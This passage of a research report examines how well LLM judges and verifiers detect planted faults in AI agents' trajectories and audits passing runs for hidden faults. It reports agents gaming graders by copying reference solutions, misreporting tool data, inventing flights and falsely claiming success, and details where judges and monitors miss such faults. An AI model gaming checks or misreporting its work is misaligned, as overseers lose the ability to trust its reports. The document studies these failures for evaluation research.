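Pairs in which the check flags both runs or neither add nothing to the score. With n pairs, the score is (b − c)/n, where b is the number of pairs in which the check flags only the faulty run and c is the number in which it flags only the clean parent. A perfect check scores 1, and a check that flags every run or no runs scores 0.

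For example, Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply in 50 runs, and a reply-only judge flagged 25 of them. In 15 of those 25 cases, the judge also flagged the parent, which contained no such promise, so it flagged only the altered run in 10 pairs. In two other pairs, it flagged only the parent. The judge's mutation score was 50%, but its paired discrimination was (10 − 2)/50, or 0.16.

Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate would not be enough, because that rate varies by type of case. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, and 10 of 16 clean runs in which the customer had already had a refund. It flagged none of the other 50 clean runs. Mohammadi could plant a skipped eligibility check only in runs that issued a refund, where the judge's false-alarm rate was highest. The judge flagged 74% of the skipped checks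 and 33% of all clean runs, an apparent advantage of 41 points, but its paired discrimination on skipped checks was zero.

### Faults that never reach the check's input

That zero follows from what the judge reads. Let V(r) be the part of run r that a check reads, and q(v) the probability that it flags an input v. For a faulty run r with clean parent r₀, the expected difference between the two verdicts is

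q(V(r)) − q(V(r₀)).

If the fault leaves the check's input unchanged, then V(r) = V(r₀) and the difference is zero. Paired discrimination is the average of these differences, so its expected value on such faults is also zero. This holds for any model and any prompt.

A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same input scores exactly zero on these faults. If its verdicts vary at random, individual pairs may differ, but the differences cancel on average. This result requires that the verdict depend only on V(r). If the judge can query the database, V(r) must include what it finds there as well as the reply.

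The result also limits a check's overall score. If a share s of the planted faults changes the check's input, expected paired discrimination can't exceed s, because the other faults contribute nothing. At the refund desk, 100 of the 300 faults change the reply, so a reply-only judge's expected score can't exceed 0.33.

A perfect end-state check would catch the 125 loud faults and miss the 175 silent ones, for a score of 0.42 and a miss rate of 58%. This split arises because Mohammadi's injector planted 50 faults of each type. Three types are always silent, two are always loud, and skipped eligibility checks are half silent and half loud. The 58% therefore reflects the mix of planted faults and does not estimate how often end-state checks miss real ones.

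### Six types of fault at the refund desk

Mohammadi's main comparison used two judges running on Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba. The reply-only judge received the request and the reply, and was instructed not to treat the missing steps as evidence of failure. The step judge received the whole trajectory and was instructed to check each step against the procedure. Of the 300 faulty runs, 251 were derived from one of the 100 clean runs, and the discrimination figures cover those 251 pairs.

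| Planted fault | Changes the reply? | Reply-only judge flagged | Paired discrimination | Step judge flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Invented argument | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Skipped precondition | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Ignored observation | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Early stop | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
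| Unsupported claim | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
| None (clean runs) | – | 33% | – | 0% | – |

For the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge gave the same verdict, confidence and explanation for the corrupted and clean runs in all 151 pairs. Its flag rates of 34% to 76% therefore measure only how often it flagged the clean replies in the cases where Mohammadi had planted each fault.

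Reporting loud and silent faults separately doesn't remove this illusion. The reply-only judge appears to detect most wrong outcomes because it flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, but 55 of its 105 flags on loud faults were on runs whose reply was identical to the parent's. After pairing, it scored 0.39 on loud faults and 0.05 on silent ones, all from the two fault types that change the reply.

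The step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. The mismatched refund amounts described earlier could have helped it flag 75 of the 200, but it flagged the other 125 without them.

The judge did much worse on invented promises, catching only nine of 50 (18%). The injector chose each promise from four sentences. The judge flagged the sentence offering a voucher as an apology all eight times it appeared, but flagged only one of the 42 runs that used the other three. The detection rate therefore depends mostly on how often the injector chose the voucher sentence.

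In one missed run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The judge checked all six steps, found that they followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Across the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the reply in 39 of its explanations, and in 11 it named the invented promise and accepted it. The judge had all the evidence it needed but rarely checked the reply against it.

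A majority vote over three samples from the step judge tripled the compute without a measurable improvement. The samples tended to make the same mistakes. For 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, none of the three samples had flagged the run.

A judge can fail at detection and still provide some useful information. The 8B judge's flags were useless for detecting faulty runs, but in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, it identified the step where Mohammadi had planted the fault.

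### What the judge sees and what it has to do

The two 14B judges differed in both their input and their instructions, so either difference could explain the gap between them. In October 2026, Mohammadi published predictions and then tested all four combinations of input and instructions. This time the 141 clean runs included every faulty run's parent.

| Judge reads | Judge's task | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed | Clean runs flagged |
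|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| All steps | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

The −0.01 comes from one pair out of 200, in which the model gave different verdicts on identical prompts. The rest of the table fits the proof. Without the steps, no instruction helped the model detect faults that left the reply unchanged.

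When the judge could see the agent's steps, its instructions still affected how well it detected some faults. Asked to judge only the reply, it flagged all 100 refunds that lacked an eligibility check or had the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 invented product codes and 6 of 50 wrong lookups. A developer who adds the steps to a judge's input without changing the prompt may therefore miss much of the benefit.

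The October runs also accidentally tested raw flag rates. Mohammadi used the same model weights and prompts as in August, with random sampling still turned off, but a newer version of the software that runs the model. The reply-only judge changed its verdict on 111 of the original 400 runs. On the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, its flag rates fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Its paired discrimination on these faults was zero both times, so it had not become worse at detecting them, although mutation scores alone would suggest that it had. The step judge changed only eight verdicts, all on faults that alter the reply.

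### The same test on patient records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied Mohammadi's design to MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents look up results and place orders in simulated patient records. Ghafouri planted 416 faults of eight types, such as wrong doses and skipped laboratory checks, in 193 runs that had passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based check. Six open models then judged the runs. When they had to check each step, their average scores were:

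| Judge reads | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| … plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| … plus the tools' responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| … plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The proof predicts the first −0.01 but not the 0.00 beside it. The faults behind the 0.00 did change the answer, and the judges still could not detect them. A false laboratory value can look as plausible as the true one to a judge that can't see the record. To be detectable, a fault must reach the check's input, and that input must also contain evidence of the fault.

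Adding the agent's reasoning reduced paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning sometimes presented the false value as fact. Ghafouri also read 40 verdicts that wrongly passed a run as safe. In nine of them, the judge's explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

A judge could also score well by reacting to signs of editing, since every faulty run contains an edit and its parent does not. To test for this, Ghafouri made 60 harmless edits, such as rearranging the fields in an order or adding a zero after a decimal. These edits had little effect on the verdicts.

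The benchmark's own grader detected 91% of the planted faults, while a perfect end-state check at the refund desk would detect only 42%. Most of Ghafouri's faults corrupted an answer or a submitted order, which the grader checks. The grader accepted all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check, just as a refund desk's end-state check would accept a run that skipped the eligibility check on a full-price order.

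Other research also suggests that a judge's input can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges passages to check, with and without the source material. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty passages flagged and the share of sound passages passed. On one benchmark, the best judge without the source scored 0.587, while the worst judge with it scored 0.775. The detection rate therefore exceeded the false-alarm rate by 0.17 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

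In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether judges could distinguish real successes from runs in which the agent wrongly claimed success, using tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Advani measured how often a judge found a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing gives 0.5. None of the five models exceeded 0.65 under any prompt, even with the full task specification.

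### Verifiers that read the state, the trajectory, both or neither

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers with different access to the evidence. The verifiers graded the work of personal-assistant agents against rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as "the saved Amazon total matches the retrieved account data". They marked each criterion as met or unmet.

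They also built their own verifier, Sauron, which can search both the final state and the trajectory. One model gathers evidence and proposes claims about it. A separate component checks each claim against its source, and Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it. For the Amazon criterion, Sauron found a total of $1,147 in the saved report but $1,832.48 in the data the agent had retrieved, so it marked the criterion unmet.

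Their test suite has 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 types of fault. For example, they removed a tool call, replaced a successful result with an error, or added a claim about an action the agent never took. Each pair tests one criterion. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate on the clean controls, averaged over the 13 types. All the verifiers could read the agent's final response and ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

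| Verifier | Also reads | Faults detected | False alarms | Difference | F1 on process criteria, unedited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and trajectory | 97% | 2% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trajectory | 78% | 42% | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Gandalf | State | 52% | 43% | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Gandalf with trajectory | State and trajectory | 74% | 7% | 0.67 | – |
| Archipelago | State | 58% | 50% | 0.08 | 0.88 |
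| Autorubric | Neither | 51% | 68% | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Autorubric with trajectory | Trajectory | 84% | 13% | 0.71 | – |

Access to the trajectory made a large difference to Gandalf and Autorubric, but it was not enough by itself. Agent-as-a-Judge had access to both sources and scored only 0.36. Sauron's lowest score was 0.69, on actions performed in the wrong order, where Autorubric with the trajectory scored 1.00.

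The low scores are hard to interpret because a verifier that always returned "met" would do about as well. In one of the 13 types, an outside service fails but the agent has done what the criterion requires, so "met" is the correct verdict for both runs. Always returning "met" would score 1 on this type and 0 on the other twelve, for an average of 0.08. Archipelago's overall score was no higher than that, and Gandalf scored 0.09 without the trajectory. Archipelago did score 1.00 when the agent's changes were missing from the final state, but it did poorly on most other types.

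Abstentions count as errors on both runs of a pair, so a verifier that abstains on every run for a type of fault scores −1. This may explain why Autorubric, when given the trajectory, scored −0.94 on faults where a stored value no longer matched the agent's report. Autorubric can't read the state, so if the edit changed only the state, it received the same input for both runs and would be expected to score zero without abstentions.

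### Why a state-only verifier does well on real process failures

The last column of the table is evidence that outcomes can reveal something about the process. It comes from 100 unedited runs, for which human annotators labelled 2,586 criteria. Of these, 411 concern the process, such as which sources the agent consulted, in what order, and whether it reported their values correctly. Gandalf achieved an F1 of 0.90 on the process criteria without being able to read the trajectory.

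Sanayei and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some steps leave evidence in the final state, and a verifier can sometimes infer from the response whether the agent did what the criterion required. For example, an agent that never opened the right account will often report the wrong total. The planted faults are designed to break such links. One type removes the action that produced a file but leaves the file in place. Across all the planted faults, Gandalf scored only 0.09.

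F1 also depends on the share of criteria that are unmet. A verifier that marked every criterion unmet would have an F1 of 0.46 if 30% were unmet, and 0.82 if 70% were. Part of the 0.90 could therefore come from the share of process criteria that were unmet. Even Autorubric, which could read neither the state nor the trajectory, had an F1 of 0.77 on process criteria, compared with 0.61 on outcome criteria.

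Still, access to the trajectory seems to help on real runs too. Averaged over eight underlying models, Gandalf's F1 was 0.07 below Sauron's on process criteria but only 0.01 below on outcome criteria. Because Gandalf and Sauron are different systems, Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron without the trajectory. Its F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81 on 860 decisions, 354 of which came from the planted-fault suite.

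An outcome check can't detect a process fault that changes nothing the check reads, but many real process failures do leave signs. The check's miss rate on real runs therefore depends on how often failures leave such signs, and a test set of faults designed to leave none can't be used to estimate that.

### More steps can mean more false alarms

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that reviewing more of an agent's work at once can make a judge worse. Their judges approved or rejected actions before the agent carried them out. Each faulty plan had a clean twin that differed only in its last action. For the main judge, Llama-3.3-70B, the results on retail tasks were:

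| Planned actions reviewed at once | Faulty plans rejected | Clean plans rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.60 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.04 |

The judge rejected the most faulty plans when it reviewed eight actions, but at that length it also rejected 29 of the 31 clean plans. For all six judges that Han and colleagues tested, the difference between the rejection rates for faulty and clean plans was largest at one or two actions.

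Much of the problem was missing evidence. The agent had not yet carried out the actions under review, so longer plans had more steps without tool results. When Han and colleagues supplied the results of the earlier actions, the judge rejected only 29% of clean eight-action plans, and the difference rose to 0.49.

### Precision when faults are rare

A developer who acts on a judge's warnings also needs to know its precision. If a share f of runs is faulty, and the judge flags a share d of faulty runs and a share a of clean ones, then

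precision = f·d / (f·d + (1−f)·a).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty. At the rates Mohammadi measured, the reply-only judge would flag 31 of the faulty runs and 314 of the clean ones, so only 9% of its warnings would be correct. Mohammadi's figures for a 5% fault rate are:

| Check | Faults detected | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step judge, 14B | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 100% |
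| Majority of three step-judge samples | 84% | 1% | 82% |
| Reply-only judge, 14B | 61% | 33% | 9% |
| Step judge, 8B | 99% | 100% | 5% |

The 8B judge's precision equals the fault rate, so its warnings are no more informative than picking runs at random.

The perfect figures are uncertain because they rest on only 100 clean runs. With no false alarms in those runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate still extends to 3.6%. At that rate, each check would flag about 34 of the 950 clean runs, and precision would be 55% for the 14B step judge and 49% for the fixed rules. Testing 1,000 clean runs without a false alarm would lower the upper limit to about 0.4% and raise the step judge's precision at that limit to 92%. Testers therefore need many more clean runs than a typical set of mutants provides.

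Precision falls further as faults become rarer. For Ghafouri's strongest judge, it was 63% if 5% of runs were faulty and 25% if 1% were. Even a check that detected 97% of faults with 2% false alarms, like Sauron on the planted pairs, would have a precision of about 72% at the 5% fault rate and 33% at the 1% rate.

Paired discrimination alone doesn't determine precision. A check that flags 80% of faulty runs and no clean ones scores 0.80, the same as one that flags every faulty run and 20% of clean ones. If 5% of runs are faulty, all of the first check's warnings will be correct, but only 21% of the second's will be. Testers should therefore report both flag rates as well as the difference.

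*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so rates measured on one agent do not generally apply to another. Mohammadi's clean runs all came from one scripted agent, and a judge could mistake a real agent's more varied behaviour for faults. To estimate precision for a particular agent, a tester needs a sample of that agent's sound runs.

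## How often passing runs hide a corrupted process

Experiments with planted faults show which faults a check can detect, but not how often real agents commit them. Several research groups have studied this by auditing runs that had passed. Their estimates of the share with a hidden fault range from about 10% to 83%, mainly because the groups count different things as faults.

### Six conditions on customer-service tasks

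Cao and colleagues, who documented the false Gold membership described earlier, ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, four times per task. GPT-5 then acted as the judge. It read every run alongside the policy and the task's expected solution, and checked six conditions:

- The agent's actions follow the policy.
- It describes the policy correctly.
- It reports accurately what its tools returned.
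- Its claims about what it has done match its tool calls.
- It respects the customer's stated wishes.
- It answers every direct question or explains why not.

A passing run that broke any of these counted as a "corrupt success". Ignoring a wish or a question isn't always corruption by the definition used here, but these faults made up only 2% to 11% of each model's errors in the airline passes. The success rates changed as follows:

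| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate with all six conditions met | Successes that broke a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral led Kimi by 7 points on the ordinary success rate but trailed it by 11 once the conditions applied. The conditions reduced consistency even more. GPT-5 solved 58% of retail tasks on all four attempts, but met every condition on all four attempts in only 24%. Neither Mistral nor Kimi exceeded 6% on this stricter measure in either domain.

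Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline passes that the judge flagged, and agreed with it on 124 of them (95%). In one of the seven errors, the judge mistook an explicit refusal for an approval. Removing all seven would lower the airline shares slightly, to about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral. The true shares could still be higher, because the review didn't include any passes the judge missed.

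The six conditions treat every violation alike. One agent charged a customer $209 after she had agreed to $69. Another said that basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning that the policy allows cabin upgrades. Each run counts as one corrupt success. The models also tended to make different mistakes. GPT-5's most common error was breaking the policy, Kimi's was misstating it, and Mistral's was misreporting data, for example by inventing a flight.

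The review also exposed faults in the benchmark. In one GPT-5 run, a simulated customer wanted to cancel a non-refundable ticket because of a family emergency. The agent refused, as the policy required, and offered her a new booking instead. She accepted, but her message also ended the conversation, so the agent never made the booking. The run passed because the task expected an unchanged database, but the grader would have failed the agent if it had made the booking, even though the booking was proper.

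### Counting every broken instruction

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) applied a stricter standard. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into lists of rules and checks each run against them. For an airline agent on τ²-bench, two of these lists together contained 104 rules. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned full marks.

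Many of these violations were breaches of message format. The instructions forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and breaches of this rule made up 449 of the 723 violations recorded for Claude across passing and failing runs. In another 11 cases, the agent did arithmetic without the required calculator. One of these sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct.

One run shows how such faults add up. A customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find the duplicates, and it correctly cancelled two bookings. AgentPex flagged four messages that combined text with a tool call and four lapses of style, such as the comment that her itinerary "now makes more sense". It also flagged the agent for not looking up the reservations again after the cancellations. That step came from AgentPex's predicted plan for the task, not from the airline's written rules,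 so leaving it out isn't corruption by the definition used here.

The 83% may not apply to other models. GPT-4.1 combined text with a tool call only 29 times in a similar number of runs. o4-mini never did, but it skipped a required identity check seven times, which neither of the other models did. Skipping the check is much more serious than formatting a message badly, though it was far rarer.

Sharma and colleagues checked 13 of AgentPex's flags by hand and found no false alarms. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong flags extends to about 25%. All 13 flags came from the telecom tasks and from one of the tool's seven evaluators. The researchers also warn that AgentPex can penalise the same mistake under two rules. This double-counting lowers a run's score but doesn't affect the 83% figure, which counts each run once.

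### Lucky passes in coding

Sahoo and colleagues audited coding runs by comparing them with other successful attempts at the same task. They merged several passing runs into a map of known routes for each of 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They then scored 1,136 passing runs from 0 to 100, each against a map built without that run. A run scores well if it covers the same steps as the known routes and moves in an orderly way from reading code to editing it to testing it. They labeled a run a Lucky Pass if it scored below 47, and 122 runs (10.7%) did.

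The cut-off came from a pilot set of 278 runs, in which a score of 46.4 best separated passing runs from failing ones. Sahoo and colleagues rounded this up to 47 and applied it to a different version of the score, which gives every passing run ten points for having passed. A Lucky Pass is therefore a passing run that earned fewer than 37 points for everything else. Nobody established by reading the runs that 47 separates lucky passes from other passes, and a higher cut-off would have produced a higher rate of Lucky Passes. The rate also depends on the choice of reference runs. It was 8.3% when the researchers rebuilt the maps from a different selection.

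A fixed set of rules sorted the 122 runs into five types, few of which are clear cases of corruption:

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs | Corruption by the definition used here? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | Not by itself, because this is waste |
| Apparently incomplete fix | 41 | Unclear, because the patch itself may be wrong |
| Quick fix with no testing | 19 | Only if the instructions required testing |
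| Valid but unusual solution | 15 | No |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Not by itself, because this is waste |

Excluding the valid but unusual solutions lowers the rate to 9.4%. The "incomplete" label is also uncertain, because it depends partly on how little the run overlaps with the map, not on the patch failing a test. For one task, two Lucky Passes contain no recorded source code edit, so either the analysis missed an edit or the tests passed without one.

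The score mainly measures disorder and distance from familiar routes, not simply waste. Redundant steps appeared in 57% of the runs rated "Ideal" and only 25% of those rated "Lucky", partly because the Ideal runs were longer and more thorough. Blind retries were about equally common in both groups, but each instance wasted an average of 11.4 steps in Lucky runs and 2.7 in Ideal runs.

The differences between models are still informative, because the same formula scored them all. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest Lucky rate, at 0.5%, and GPT-4.1 the highest, at 23.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were Lucky. It produced 17 of the 19 quick fixes that involved no testing.

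### Weak tests and gamed graders

The audits so far mostly concern how an agent reached an acceptable result. In coding, a run can also pass with a wrong result because the tests are too weak. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used mutation testing to measure this. A language model first wrote extra tests for code that the original SWE-bench Verified tests had barely exercised. It then wrote plausible but wrong versions of each reference solution, and added tests to reject those that still passed.

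Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 top-ranked agents, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. They analysed 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

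This figure depends on how good the new tests are. An earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches, about 1%. New tests can also be too demanding. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their tests required details of the reference solution that a correct patch need not share. They corrected those tests before counting. Excluding those tasks instead would have left 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites older, lower estimates of 7.8% and 12.75% from smaller samples.

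Human reviewers are stricter still. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers whether they would accept patches written by AI agents. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their work after feedback.

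Neither a wrong patch nor a rejected one proves that the agent's reasoning was corrupted. An agent can work carefully from the evidence and still overlook an unusual input. Tests may also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, developers often write them to confirm one particular change.

Some agents pass by gaming the grader, for example by finding the reference solution and copying it. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks for this. Their language-model judges confirmed a violation only if the record showed how the agent had gamed the grader, that it had done so knowingly, and that this was relevant to the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose and then fell across successive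 models:

| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 73% (Claude Fable 5) | 11% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

These figures are the shares of tasks, not runs, with at least one violation in a passing attempt. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to improved model behavior, because some models may have had easier access to the reference solutions than others.

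The number of passing runs can also change between models. If an agent stops cheating on a task that it can't solve honestly, the run fails and drops out of an audit of passes. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. But this explains little of the improvement, because on the 36 tasks that both models passed, the violation rate still fell from 67% for Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1.

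Luo and colleagues also recorded passes that were undeserved but not deliberately gamed. One agent retrieved only the opening words of an article, then claimed that the article directly stated the answer. That run counts as corrupted under this report's definition, although it wouldn't count towards the rates in the table. Two of the researchers independently labelled runs as legitimate or undeserved, and they disagreed on 5 of the 39. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, was only 0.25, although kappa can be low when nearly all cases belong to one category.

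Gaming is more common in some agents than in others. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, audited 1,393 runs by seven agents for signs of gaming, such as added tests that could never fail. The rate was 1.5% or less for five agents, 5.4% for Gemini 3.1 and 17.0% for Qwen3. Its judges examined failing runs as well as passing ones, so these rates aren't shares of passing runs.

### Why the estimates differ so much

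The main audits of passing runs compare as follows:

| Audit | Passing runs | What counts against a pass | Labeller | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Three models on τ-bench | Breaking any of six conditions | GPT-5, with a human review of 131 flagged runs | 27% to 78% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 58 runs by one model on τ²-bench | Breaking any extracted rule or departing from a predicted plan | GPT-5 mini, with a human check of 13 flags | 83% |
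| Sahoo and colleagues | 1,136 runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified | A process score below 47 | Fixed formula | 10.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 patches by 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified | Failing stronger tests | Tests written by a language model and corrected by hand | 19.8% |
| METR | Patches for three SWE-bench projects | Maintainers would not merge the patch | Four maintainers | About 50% |
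| Luo and colleagues | Matched tasks on SWE-Bench Pro | Deliberately gaming the grader | Language-model judges | 0% to 73% of tasks |

The rates differ mostly because the studies define a corrupted process differently. An agent that wrote to a customer while calling a tool would fail the AgentPex audit but could meet all six of Cao and colleagues' conditions. A coding agent that invented a fact but worked in an orderly way could avoid the Lucky label.

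Checking more rules flags more runs, even if agents rarely break any one rule. If an agent breaks each rule in 1% of runs, independently, about 6% of its runs will break at least one of six rules, and 65% will break at least one of 104. A stricter severity threshold would lower the share of runs flagged, because many runs contain only minor faults. None of these audits weights its headline share by harm, so the 83% doesn't measure how many passes could have hurt a customer.

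The share also varies by domain and model. Under the same judge and conditions, Kimi's share was 56% on retail tasks and 38% on airline tasks, while GPT-5's was 27% on both. The share varied more between models than between domains, ranging from 27% to 76% on retail tasks. In the coding audit, ten of the 47 tasks accounted for 63% of the Lucky Passes.

A judge's false alarms can inflate a low corruption rate. Suppose 10% of passes are corrupted, and a judge detects 90% of those but also flags 20% of the sound ones. It would flag 27% of all passes (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2). False alarms on this scale don't explain the τ-bench airline results. For GPT-5, human reviewers found only two wrong flags among about 90 sound passes.

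The safest comparisons are between models in the same audit or between two sets of tests on the same patches. The figures of 10.7% and 83% don't show that coding agents follow procedures better than customer-service agents. Averaging the table's last column wouldn't give a general rate of corruption either.

### Agents that claim success after failing

The reverse error, in which an agent fails but reports that it succeeded, is also common. Advani calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. An end-state check catches it, so it never appears among corrupt passes.

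Of the 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models that Advani studied, 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures (36%), the agent claimed success in its last message. In 753, the agent reported failure, asked for confirmation or handed the customer over, and the other 361 were unclear. False claims of success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but it tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

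The rate was 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can independently check the result. This check might discourage false claims, but telecom is the only domain that has it, so other differences could explain the gap.

Advani identified the claims by searching the last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed". Human labels agreed with this method in 91.5% of 200 cases. The method can misclassify an agent that truthfully reports an action it should not have taken.

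A second dataset, from AppWorld, avoids this reliance on wording because agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents had recorded "success" in 76%. These figures exclude two agent designs that always recorded "success" when they finished.

The judges seem to perform poorly on these runs partly because the agents sound confident. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges scored runs with a confident claim 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs that admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Hiding the last message from the judges helped only a little.

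When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, a simple classifier that learned from word frequencies found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the classifier's flags were wrong, and it was much less accurate when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

### From corrupt passes to a miss rate

These audits report the share of passing runs that were corrupted, which is the corrupt-pass share, not the miss rate. To calculate a miss rate, auditors must also count the corrupted runs that failed, using the same definition of corruption and the same judge. Without that count, they need the other two rates in the formula given earlier.

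Averages published by Cao and colleagues suggest that the grader passed roughly 40% to 63% of GPT-5's corrupted runs on the airline tasks. GPT-5 made 200 runs, of which 120 passed and 80 failed. The judge flagged 32 of the passing runs as corrupted. Across all 200 runs, 32 broke the policy-compliance condition, and 13 of those passed, so at least 19 failing runs were corrupted. The failing runs had 49 violations across all six conditions, so at most 49 were corrupted. The grader therefore passed 32 of between 51 and 81 corrupted runs.

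The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Model, airline tasks | Corrupt-pass share | Approximate miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 40% to 63% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 38% | 27% to 53% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 78% | 34% to 38% |

These ranges assume the judge's flags are correct, and the manual review of 131 cases didn't cover failing runs. Even so, they show how much the two measures can differ. Mistral's corrupt-pass share is almost three times GPT-5's, yet the grader probably missed a smaller share of Mistral's corrupted runs. Mistral broke one or more conditions in at least 84% of its airline runs, so corrupted runs made up most of its passes even though most corrupted runs failed.

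## What process supervision shows about checking steps

Since at least 2022, researchers who train language models on maths problems have compared checking answers with checking steps. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final result, such as whether the answer matches a key, while process supervision gives it feedback on each step. The feedback can go directly to the model that solves the problems or to a reward model, a second model that learns to score solutions. An outcome reward model estimates whether the whole solution is correct, and a process reward model scores every step.

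Outcome supervision has the same weakness as an outcome check, because it ignores the steps.

### Wrong steps behind right answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a mild example. A man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The model correctly worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12.

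They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model determined the final choice. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in 200 right-answer solutions from each version. The last column is the corrupt-pass share of an answer key:

| Training | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
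|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
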